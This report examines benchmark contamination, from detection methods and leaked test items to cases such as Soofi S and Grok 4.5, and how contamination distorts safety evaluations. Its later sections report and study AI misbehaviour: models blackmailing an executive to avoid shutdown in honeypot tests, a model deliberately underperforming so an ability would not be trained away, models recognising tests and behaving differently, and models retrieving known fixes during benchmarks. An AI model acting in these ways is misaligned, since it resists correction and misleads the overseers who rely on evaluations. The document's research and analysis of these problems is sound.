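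Braun tried to subtract the part of the probe's success that came from surface differences. The probe read the model's activations before the answer appeared, because activations after the answer partly reflect whether the model could solve the problem. The correction for surface differences was itself an estimate, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation that the test allowed for. Accounting for this raised one result's p-value from 0.0075, which had looked significant, to 0.0745. The method found no contamination even in models whose makers had deliberately added test items to the training data, so a negative result doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

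Later training can also weaken the traces of contamination. In the OLMo-7B experiment by Bordt and colleagues, it also removed most of the score inflation, so a detector that found few traces afterwards would correctly suggest that little inflation remained. Training that hid the traces but kept the inflation would be a more serious problem, and Zawalski and colleagues concede that someone might design it. They tested simpler methods, such as fine-tuning on cropped or altered items, and CoDeC still gave high contamination scores.

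### Base models that recite the test

Recitation is much harder to explain without exposure to the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four open base models for it on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could continue writing after its answer. The paper counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued through HumanEval in order and reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

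The researchers also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item wrong. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | GPQA items recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
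| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The recitation is strong evidence of contamination, but the Anti-Hack score is a poor estimate of skill because it counts every recited item as a failure, even if the model could have solved it. We can calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the other items from the published figures. On GPQA, it answered about 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so memorisation could account for all of ERNIE's lead there. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, ERNIE recited 85% of the items and its Anti-Hack score was 14%, but it answered 99% of the recited items and 97% of the others correctly.

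The items that ERNIE didn't recite are an imperfect control, because some may have been in the training data without meeting the strict rule for a match, and the group as a whole may be easier or harder than the recited items. Comparing the two groups is still more informative than giving the model zero on every item it memorized.

The matching rule causes further problems. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but partly different reference solutions. ERNIE recited almost all of the questions in both, yet its Anti-Hack score was 3.7% on one and 78.7% on the other. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having memorised it. The researchers say these matches are not evidence of leakage but still include them in the averages, where the matches account for more than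 a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

The evidence also doesn't establish the trend in the title. The base-model test included no earlier models for comparison. Another test compared two successive models, Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An automatic judge looked for cases where a model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. While solving tasks, the older model stated such rules on 1 of 63 and the newer one on 9. When the models were asked to list their instructions, the numbers were 6 and 34 of 66. The increase is worrying, but it comes from one developer's models and doesn't show that contamination is accelerating across the industry.

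The paper also repeats the MaxxBench comparison on 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with overfitting to individual tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model that had never seen the original tasks would help show how much harder the changes made them.

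### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with access to a computer may be able to look up an answer during the test instead of remembering it. This is a serious problem for benchmarks built from old software bugs, because the repairs are already public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an investigation by Cursor, which makes coding software. An AI auditor read 731 of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successful ones. It had found most of these repairs on the public web and others in the project's stored history, which included the later change that fixed the bug.

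Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

These results also show why it's a mistake to mark every suspect answer wrong. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, removing them all would leave a score of about 32%. But it scored 73% in the rerun with the web blocked, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the repair. Some of the 14-point drop may even come from losing access to documentation that a programmer would normally use.

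Cursor sells a model that competes with Claude and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in casting doubt on public scores. But it reported a larger drop for its own model than for any other on SWE-Bench Pro. It also acknowledges that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that models made more attempts to find answers when told to work without stopping.

Retrieval and memorisation can both make a model score higher on a benchmark than on a fresh set of items, but only retrieval depends on what the model can access during the test. Evaluators can therefore separate them by running the same items with and without access to the answers. The 73% that remains without access may still include repairs that the model memorised in training.

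### Private benchmarks and saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 language benchmarks and finds no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. A benchmark is saturated when the scores of the top models are too close together to distinguish reliably, and 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. If leaked items were the main reason for rising scores, we might expect private benchmarks to remain useful for longer than public ones. The paper concludes that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone.

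The evidence that public and private benchmarks are equally likely to be saturated is very weak, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, Fisher's exact test on the counts would not have found a significant difference from the public ones. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private. It also measured saturation at only one point in time, so it doesn't show how fast either kind became saturated.

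The measure is debatable. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error for a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 1,000 items counts as having about 32. Suppose the best model scores 80% on it and the fifth-best scores 75%. The difference is 2.7 standard errors by the ordinary formula, which is significant, but the index comes to about 0.80, which they class as high saturation. When they used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category.

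Secrecy could still prevent contamination even if a finding of equal saturation were well supported. A developer who can't train on private items can still practise the format, make similar problems or improve the model. All of these can bring the top scores together, and saturation is good news when real improvement causes it. To measure what secrecy contributes, researchers could split a new benchmark at random, publish one half, and track the scores of successive models on both. The halves would be equally difficult at the start, apart from chance, so a growing gap would be evidence of exposure to the published items.

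## What counts as evidence that a benchmark was targeted on purpose

Outsiders often accuse a developer of cheating when they find test items in its model's training data. To judge that accusation, an investigator needs records of the decisions people made while preparing the data, training the model and publishing the results, because scores alone show very little about what the developer wanted or knew.

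### Four states of mind

Suppose a lab trains a model on a reworded copy of the ferry problem, then publishes the model's score on the benchmark that contains the original. The people responsible could have been in any of four positions.

1. They were aiming at the score. They paid someone to reword the item because they wanted the model to do better on that benchmark.
2. They knew the item was there. The copy arrived by some other route, but somebody noticed it before release and they published the score anyway.
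3. They failed to check. Nobody knew about the copy, although a search that any competent team could have run would have found it.
4. They couldn't have known. The copy's influence came, for example, through a teacher model whose own training data is secret.

These positions don't form a single scale of guilt. A laboratory can aim at a score without using any test items, by buying data that resembles the benchmark. People in a large laboratory also know different things, and the engineer who noticed the copied test items may never have spoken to the person who wrote the release announcement.

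As detection methods improve, teams can find contamination they once had no way of knowing about, and missing it becomes a failure to check. A team that trained only on web pages and searched them for exact matches once had a fair excuse for missing reworded benchmark items. That excuse is weaker for a team that now trains on trillions of machine-rewritten tokens, because researchers have published ways to search by meaning.

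### What a gap in scores adds

In this example with invented figures, an observer learns that a model scores six points lower on a fresh paired set than on the original benchmark. Before seeing this gap, she thought there was a 5% chance that the developer had trained on the items deliberately, a 35% chance that copies had entered the training data by accident, and a 60% chance that the data contained too few copies to matter. She also estimates how often each of these would lead to a gap of that size.

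| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a gap | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate training on the items | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 13% |
| Accidental contamination | 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 74% |
| No contamination that matters | 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 13% |

By Bayes' rule, each final probability is the product in that row divided by the sum of the three products, which is 23.5%. The observer can now be fairly confident that the model saw the items, since the combined probability of the first two explanations has risen from 40% to 87%. But she has learned little about which of the two is right. For that question, the rule is

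odds after = odds before × (chance of the gap if deliberate / chance of the gap if accidental)

The odds of deliberate targeting to accidental contamination were 1 to 7. The gap multiplies them by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises them only to about 1 to 6.

Even that small shift depends on an assumption about how developers cheat. A developer who wants to hide deliberate training has good reason to reword the items first, and training on reworded copies leaves only a small gap. A large gap can therefore be a sign of carelessness. If deliberate training would lead to a six-point gap only 20% of the time, seeing one slightly lowers the probability that the developer acted deliberately, to just under 5%.

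Now suppose the observer obtains an order in which the laboratory asks a supplier to reword the benchmark's items for training. She thinks outsiders would find such a document in 20% of deliberate cases and 0.2% of other cases, where it might be forged or misunderstood. The probability of deliberate training then rises from the 13% in the table to 94%.

The written order also brings people with different initial suspicions closer to agreement. A harsher critic might start with a 30% chance of deliberate training and 35% for each of the other two explanations. Based on the gap alone, this critic would raise the chance of deliberate training to 48%, while the first observer would put it at 13%. After reading the order as well, they would put it at 99% and 94%.

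### Records that bear on intent

A data recipe, which lists a model's training sources and their sizes, can show how benchmark items got into the training data. If a laboratory generated synthetic problems with a prompt that quotes the benchmark's ferry problem, somebody chose to put the problem in that prompt. An accident is much more likely if the problem came in with 10,000 other pages from a teachers' forum.

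Purchase orders and instructions to contractors record what the buyer asked for. An order that specifies a leaderboard and a target rank is direct evidence that the buyer was aiming at a score, whereas an order for "spreadsheet tasks" could be meant to correct a weakness. Neither order establishes that the contractors used test items.

Repetition counts show how much a developer valued a source. If a model is trained on most of its data once and on one small file 50 times, somebody probably decided that the file mattered. The count doesn't show whether that person knew everything the file contained. Developers also repeat small collections because good text is scarce.

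Logs of checkpoint selection record which versions the developer compared and by what test. Most developers look at benchmark scores when they choose, so using a benchmark this way is weak evidence of deliberate targeting. The evidence is stronger if a team keeps a checkpoint that scores two points higher than the alternatives on one famous test but worse on everything else.

A developer's choice of which results to publish can also be evidence of targeting. An investigator can ask how many versions the developer tested before it reported one, whether customers received the version with the published score, and whether rival models had the same prompts and settings. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with results from its own runs and found that most agreed closely, so systematic exaggeration in reporting appears to be rare. This kind of comparison can't detect memorisation,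 because the model will get the same inflated score whoever runs the test.

A developer's conduct after discovery is weaker evidence, because one that cheated also has reason to apologise and withdraw the score once caught. It is stronger evidence of an innocent mistake when the developer does something a cheat would have reason to avoid, such as naming other affected tests that nobody had asked about or releasing data that outsiders might use to find more.

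### Soofi S: deliberate practice and an accidental leak

Almost all of these records are public for Soofi S, an open German and English model that a German research consortium released in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source of the model's pretraining data and how many times the training mixture repeated each one.

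The model has 31.6 billion parameters, uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. In the second of three training phases, the team concentrated on high-quality text and lowered the learning rate. It also added QA-base, a dataset it had designed to contain reworded versions of the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Droste and colleagues openly acknowledge that this was deliberate practice on benchmark-style questions, and they compare it with similar material in the data for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

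The mixture repeated QA-base ten times, while no other source in that phase appeared more than twice. Even with the repetition, QA-base supplied only 3.3 billion of the phase's 6.3 trillion tokens, or about 0.05%. The team clearly wanted the model to absorb this material, but the repetition is poor evidence that they knew about any test items in QA-base, since they also repeated their best German web text 8.4 times in the first phase.

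Shortly after the release, people outside the consortium found reworded GPQA questions in the published dataset, including some from the Diamond subset, on which the team had reported scores. Some of the reworded questions were in English and others in machine-translated German. The team checked its records and confirmed the finding.

GPQA got into QA-base because its only split, which contains the whole test, has the default name "train" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the dataset. The program that built QA-base chose splits by name, so it treated the test as training data when it should have left GPQA out. The team then audited the rest of QA-base and found that the same fault had let in three more tests: TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods; BLiMP, which tests English grammar; and the Inverse Scaling tasks, on which larger models had done worse than smaller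 ones.

During the second phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 correct answers out of 198. The team had been watching the scores and saw nothing odd. The score did not jump when the contaminated data came in, and over the same period HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and MMLU's science and mathematics questions by 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of reworded test material inflates scores slowly, which looks just like real progress on a graph.

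A sudden jump would have been surprising anyway, because the team shuffled the data evenly within each phase, which spread the GPQA questions over more than 6 trillion tokens. If QA-base held one version of each question per language, the model was trained on each question about ten times in English and ten in German. We can't tell how many of the 22 extra correct answers came from this repetition, because the team reports no run on the same mixture without the leaked items. The change of phase alone could have produced some of them, since it evidently improved results on other tests.

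The evidence strongly suggests that the contamination was accidental. One simple mistake explains all four leaks, and three of the leaked tests were not in the team's evaluation, so the team had nothing to gain from including those three. The team also published the contaminated file, which is further evidence of an accident. This evidence is slightly weakened because the consortium had promised to release its data, and a missing dataset would have attracted attention. Of the four states of mind, a failure to check fits best, because GPQA's documentation would have shown that the split was a test. The team accepts that it was responsible for checking this.

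The team meant the model to practise on reworded benchmark questions but didn't mean to include test questions among them, so its use of this one small dataset was partly deliberate and partly accidental.

According to the log of how it chose its final model, the team also compared 22 merged versions, each made by averaging the parameters of several checkpoints, with the checkpoint it had already selected. Across four summary measures in English and German, the best merge had an average rank of 3.00 and the selected checkpoint 9.25, where lower is better. The team kept its checkpoint because it was slightly more accurate in English (77.39% against 77.28%). A team determined to publish the highest possible numbers might have chosen the merge, but the differences are so small that this is only faint evidence against deliberate targeting. The team had also used benchmark averages to choose among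 12 mixtures of German and other non-English text in small trial runs, which is ordinary development practice.

### What the Soofi team changed

The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models it compared, and reported that the rankings stayed the same. It also withdrew a group of "held-out" benchmarks, which were meant to serve as a check on the others, because the group included GPQA, which had leaked.

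The team also treated every model alike when it corrected another error. This matters for judging intent because a developer has much less reason to look for mistakes that hurt a rival's model than for those that hurt its own. The team's first settings for a set of 500 competition mathematics problems cut off long solutions before they reached an answer, so it raised the limit and reran all the models. The score of Soofi S rose from 9.8% to 79.4%, and that of Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, rose from 5.6% to 64.0%.

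To prevent another leak, the team now checks each benchmark split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which corrects the fault that caused this one. The team also screens the final data with an n-gram filter, but that filter would probably have missed most of the leaked items because they were reworded or translated.

Even with GPQA removed, the deliberate practice may still affect the model's scores on other benchmarks. Soofi S scores higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on MBPP (70.2% to 67.5%) but lower on LBPP (31.0% to 38.1%), a coding benchmark designed with contamination in mind. We would expect roughly this pattern if practice had improved scores on familiar benchmarks but not the underlying skill. But Nemotron's data included a larger share of coding exercises in question-and-answer form, which could explain its lead on LBPP.

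The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that consortium members such as Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS argued in their defence that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the fault only because the data was published. The team released about 152,000 individual results for others to check. The company ellamind also tested the model on questions it had withheld, and according to The Decoder this confirmed the original results. But ellamind belongs to the consortium and employs two of the four people credited with evaluating the model, so a retest by someone with no stake in the model would be more convincing.

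### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

The evidence about Grok 4.5 comes mainly from the companies that made it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was launching the model after acquiring Cursor, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as jointly trained. Cursor also wrote and runs the benchmark CursorBench, so Grok 4.5 was tested on a benchmark from a company that SpaceXAI had acquired.

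According to the newsletter post *Model Drop*, Cursor disclosed that a snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, and it pulled CursorBench from the launch materials. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's tasks come from real Cursor sessions. The leak's effect depends on how many of those sessions involved work on Cursor's own software, because the snapshot might contain the finished code that those tasks ask for. If few did, most of the benchmark would be unaffected.

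The withdrawal may also have been incomplete. Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 described a chart of results that included CursorBench. The chart might predate the decision to remove CursorBench, or Cursor might have removed the benchmark only from some pages.

Cursor had a commercial reason to keep quiet, so the disclosure makes deliberate cheating less likely. But outsiders can't inspect the data as they could with Soofi S, so they have to take Cursor's word that the inclusion was accidental. They also can't tell whether someone knew about the snapshot during training or only discovered it afterwards.

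As with Soofi S, the training involved a deliberate choice as well as an accident. Cursor says that the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers work with AI agents in its software. CursorBench takes its tasks from the same kind of sessions, so the training would have resembled the benchmark even without the leaked code. Cursor has a good reason to train on this data, because its customers will use the model in those sessions. A high score on uncontaminated CursorBench items would suggest that Grok is good at helping Cursor's users, but it would be a less fair way to compare Grok with models from companies that don't have the data.

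The close relationship has continued with Grok 4.7, a later model that Cursor jointly trained. Cursor's page for the model lists a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. New benchmark items can remove a leak, but they don't give rival developers access to Cursor's sessions.

### Leaderboard variants, privileged access and instructions to contractors

Three disputes from 2024 and 2025 involve other kinds of evidence. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high rank for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different one. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

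This is good evidence that Meta was aiming at the leaderboard, but very weak evidence for a separate accusation that spread at the same time, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. LMArena has no fixed set of answers to memorise, so the version that did well there could have done so without training on any test items. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied the accusation.

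In the dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the evidence was that OpenAI had the opportunity to target the benchmark. The company had paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people learned of the arrangement only in December 2024, around when OpenAI announced a record score for o3. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that it was holding back some problems for independent tests. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the benchmark to guide o3's development and had downloaded it only after finalizing the training data.

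Access to the problems should make an observer more suspicious from the start, since a developer can't deliberately train on items it has never had, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used them. A verbal agreement is hard for outsiders to verify, so comparing the model's scores on the shared and withheld problems would give better evidence than either company's assurance.

The clearest evidence of purpose came from instructions to contractors. Business Insider reported in July 2025, based on internal documents, that contractors working on xAI's Grok through the data company Scale AI were told to help it climb a web-development leaderboard and beat a Claude model. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The head of LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that collecting data for such improvements is a normal part of model development. He may well be right, and the documents contain no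 sign that anyone trained on test items. If the contractors' work made Grok better at building websites in general, it would have deserved the higher rank.

The table sets out the evidence in each case and a further record that would help to settle what remains uncertain.

| Case | Evidence of aiming at a score | Evidence of test items in training | Useful further record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | Planned practice on reworded benchmark questions | Outsiders found the items and the team confirmed them | A second training run without the leaked items |
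| Grok 4.5 | Training on data close to the benchmark, with a good commercial reason | Cursor's reported disclosure about its codebase | A list of tasks whose solutions were in the snapshot |
| Llama 4 | A special version for the leaderboard | An accusation that Meta denied | An outside search of the training data |
| o3 and FrontierMath | None beyond access and funding | None beyond access | Logs of who opened the problems and when |
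| xAI's contractors | Instructions that named the leaderboard | None | The prompts that the contractors worked on |

### Why intent matters if the distortion is the same

Intent mostly doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how good a model is, and it is a poor guide to which training is legitimate. It matters more when people decide how to respond to a developer. Most of us would blame a laboratory more for paying to have test items reworded than for failing to notice them in its training data, and more for publishing a score it knew to be wrong than for making an honest mistake. Carelessness can still deserve blame, because a team that ignores a well-known risk and then advertises a record score has treated its readers badly, even if it never meant to deceive them.

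Intent also affects how likely the problem is to recur. The Soofi team could find and replace the failed line of reasoning in its program. A developer that trained on a test to improve its rank will have the same motive when the next benchmark appears, so correcting one dataset achieves little. Careless developers can also repeat their mistakes, and there may be many more of them. In the invented example above, accidental contamination started out seven times as likely as deliberate training. If the real ratio is close to that, better routine checks would remove more inflated scores than fraud investigations would.

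In practice, deliberate targeting differs most from accidental contamination in how the developer reacts to a new check. Suppose an evaluator announces that it will compare scores on original and reworded items. The announcement doesn't affect what a web crawl picks up by accident, so the check will detect accidental exact copies as well next year as it does now. But a developer determined to raise its score can train on reworded copies, and the comparison will then find little or nothing. Passing a published check is therefore evidence against carelessness, but much weaker evidence against cheating. To detect cheating, evaluators need tests that the developer can't see or predict.

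Developers who publish their training data are also easier to investigate. Outsiders found the GPQA questions because the Soofi team had published QA-base, and Spiesberger and colleagues could find copies of test items in Olmo 3's data because it was public too. If a model's data is secret, nobody can make a similar discovery unless the model reproduces the test or the developer admits to using it.

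Suppose ten developers publish their data and ten keep it secret, and half of each group have contaminated models. If outsiders detect 80% of the cases in the open group and 10% of those in the secret group, they will find on average four cases in the first and half a case in the second. A reader who counts scandals would conclude that open developers are eight times as careless, even though contamination is equally common in both groups. If a public leak also damages a developer's reputation, while secrecy has no penalty, developers have a commercial reason to publish less.

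Evaluators can reduce this unfairness by asking every developer for the same evidence. A developer that won't release its training data could let an independent auditor search the data, or submit its model to a fresh test. If it does neither, the absence of a known leak is no reason to trust its scores more than those of a developer that published its data and corrected the problems people found.

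## The same distinctions in tests of dangerous capability and behaviour

Laboratories also use test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Behaviour tests measure whether it tends to do harm when it has the chance. If a model has trained on a test's items or close copies, a capability test will usually make it look more dangerous than it is, and a behaviour test will usually make it look safer.

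### Public benchmarks in safety decisions

OpenAI says that tracking progress in coding is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and decide on safeguards. Contamination in SWE-bench Verified therefore affected a measurement used for safety as well as advertising. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Many tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look less capable than they were. But engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the main fault was tests lax enough for an incomplete fix to pass, which made models look more capable.

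Anthropic chooses safeguards partly by comparing models. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 protections similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Mythos 5 at computer-security tasks. An inflated score for either model could have distorted that comparison. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 5's security skills probably came from its general abilities, since the company had not optimised it for such work. But a model that learned to find security flaws through ordinary programming practice is as useful to an attacker as one trained specifically to find them.

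### False alarms and missed dangers

If a model has memorised walkthroughs of 50 old break-ins, a test made from those break-ins will make it seem able to break into unfamiliar systems, even if it can't. The developer may then delay the release or restrict customers who wanted the model for defence. That is usually a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous model, but after several false alarms, staff may blame contamination for a high score that reflects real ability. Memorised walkthroughs can also be dangerous, because an attacker can use them against any computer whose owner hasn't fixed the flaw.

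A capability test can also make a model look weaker than it is. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report on the model, the non-profit Apollo Research describes evidence that an early version deliberately did badly on tests when the context suggested that a high score would lead to the ability being trained away.

A model may also score poorly because it lacks practice with the task. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model rarely completed a secret side task without being caught, but the company had not fine-tuned it for the test, so it might have succeeded under other circumstances. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know the most a model could do, so they have good reason to let it practise the test's task. But too much practice can also mislead them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude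 Mythos Preview argues that training a model directly to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning would make it unrealistically good at keeping secrets.

### What contamination does to a forecast

Laboratories also use trends to predict when a model will need stronger safeguards. In this invented series, contamination grows with each generation of models.

| Generation | Tasks the model can really do (%) | Points from contamination | Score (%) |
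|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| 3 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 4 | 55 | 12 | 67 |

If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 75%, a forecaster who extrapolates from the scores will expect the fifth generation to cross it, but at the real rate of progress no model will cross it until the eighth generation.

Now suppose the laboratory removes the leaked items before training the fifth generation, and real ability rises by 12 points, the largest increase in the series. The new model scores 67%, the same as the previous one, so progress appears to have stopped. Cleaning the training data can therefore hide a growing danger unless the laboratory also retests the older models on fresh items.

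### Training against a blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of tests built on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI assistant at a company could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. All the leading models Anthropic tested were surprisingly likely to do it. A test that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave is called a honeypot.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining had ended before the tests became public. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similarly structured dilemmas, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant had resisted the unethical option. For a second version, they instructed the model that wrote the responses to think about values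 such as openness and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong.

The researchers also wrote a very different dataset, in which the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical problem. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over honeypots for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

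| Training data | Approximate tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Look-alike dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15 |
| Look-alike dilemmas, with better reasoning | 30 million | 3 |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1 |

The last two rows look equally good, so the researchers used automated audits as a control. In these audits, other Claude models act out a broad range of situations and grade the tested model's responses. Training on look-alikes did not reduce misalignment (behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions) in these held-out audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on look-alikes is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

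A hypothetical example shows how misleading the honeypot score could be. Suppose a model trained on look-alikes misbehaves in 1% of situations that resemble the honeypots but still in 22% of other risky situations. If only 5% of the risky situations it meets in use resemble the honeypots, its overall rate of misbehaviour in risky situations is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 22%, or about 21%.

The experiment doesn't show that a dataset generalises better simply because it is unlike the test. Claude also rewrote the advice to follow Anthropic's "constitution", a document describing how the model should behave, and without that rewriting the rate was 19%. Rewriting the look-alike responses in the same way would make the comparison fairer. The team had also tried many datasets against the same honeypots, so some of the advice dataset's success there may be due to selection. The audit result is better evidence,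 although Anthropic designed the audit and Claude models graded it.

Other data unlike the honeypots also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained only two production models on the look-alikes, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions on just two of about 52,000 honeypot prompts. With so many prompts, that rate is statistically very precise, but the prompts were variations on a few scenarios, so the result is little evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or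 either of the 4.6 models.

Before the release, Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The model refused or remarked on the set-up in about 13% of audit transcripts, usually when the scenario was strange. Anthropic did not fully understand why, but expected it was related to safety training on behaviours "broadly similar" to some of those Anthropic was testing. A model that has learned what a test looks like may behave well only when it recognises one.

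There was some evidence that the improvement extended beyond the honeypots. In an audit with about 400 different starting instructions, Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was more than 50% better than Sonnet 4's. In outside tests of an early version, the UK AI Security Institute found that it acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research found no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12% in other models.

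None of these results isolates the effect of the look-alikes, because Anthropic had changed other parts of the training too. The institute also built its tests partly from Anthropic's auditing tool and the original honeypot scenario, so these tests were not a fully independent control. In the institute's scenarios, the early version mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low rate of deception.

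Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represented its awareness of being tested. Even then, the worst rates of misbehaviour were lower than those of earlier models. This suggests that awareness wasn't the whole explanation, if the suppression worked well enough.

Anthropic chose not to publish full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies, because the model often said it was in a test and the suite contained many variants of only three scenarios. The decision was sensible because a rate near zero would have looked like strong evidence of safety.

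Training on the look-alikes can't be the only reason models recognise tests, because later models did not train on them and still recognised tests. Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in training or a test roughly as often as Opus 4.5 did, and this had a moderate effect on its behaviour. Anthropic also reported "concerning hints" related to test awareness in Opus 4.8.

### Later disclosures about training data

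In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic says that it used none of its specific test scenarios in training and generated several prompts anew for each test run. It did train the model on separate synthetic data about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not on data about the most serious kinds of sabotage it tests for. Because of this training, a good sycophancy result warrants more caution than a good sabotage result.

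Anthropic also stated, incorrectly, in the Opus 4.6 report that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to appear in any particular way. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something harmful. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to write such reasoning whatever it does. In the Mythos report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the programs that assign rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos's reinforcement-learning episodes, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6.

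This seems to have been an accident, since Anthropic disclosed the error itself and acknowledged that it might have affected how the model reasons. The company doesn't know how large the effect was.

### Fixing a failure and keeping a way to measure it

A developer that finds its model committing blackmail should try to stop it, and the obvious way is to train against that behaviour. Anthropic considers this reasonable for narrow faults. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, the developer can train it on those requests, because the developer only wants the model to answer them properly. Blackmail in a fictional office is more likely to be a sign of a broader fault, and training on similar scenarios may stop the blackmail without fixing that fault.

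Anthropic's solution is to separate the scenarios that reveal a problem from those used to correct it.

1. Audits and monitoring of real use form an outer layer, on which the company does not train. It also doesn't check trial remedies against this layer.
2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff build a small test that recreates it and try possible remedies against that test.
3. The training data for the remedy comes from a third kind of scenario, unlike either of the others.
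4. The outer layer then shows whether the remedy works more widely.

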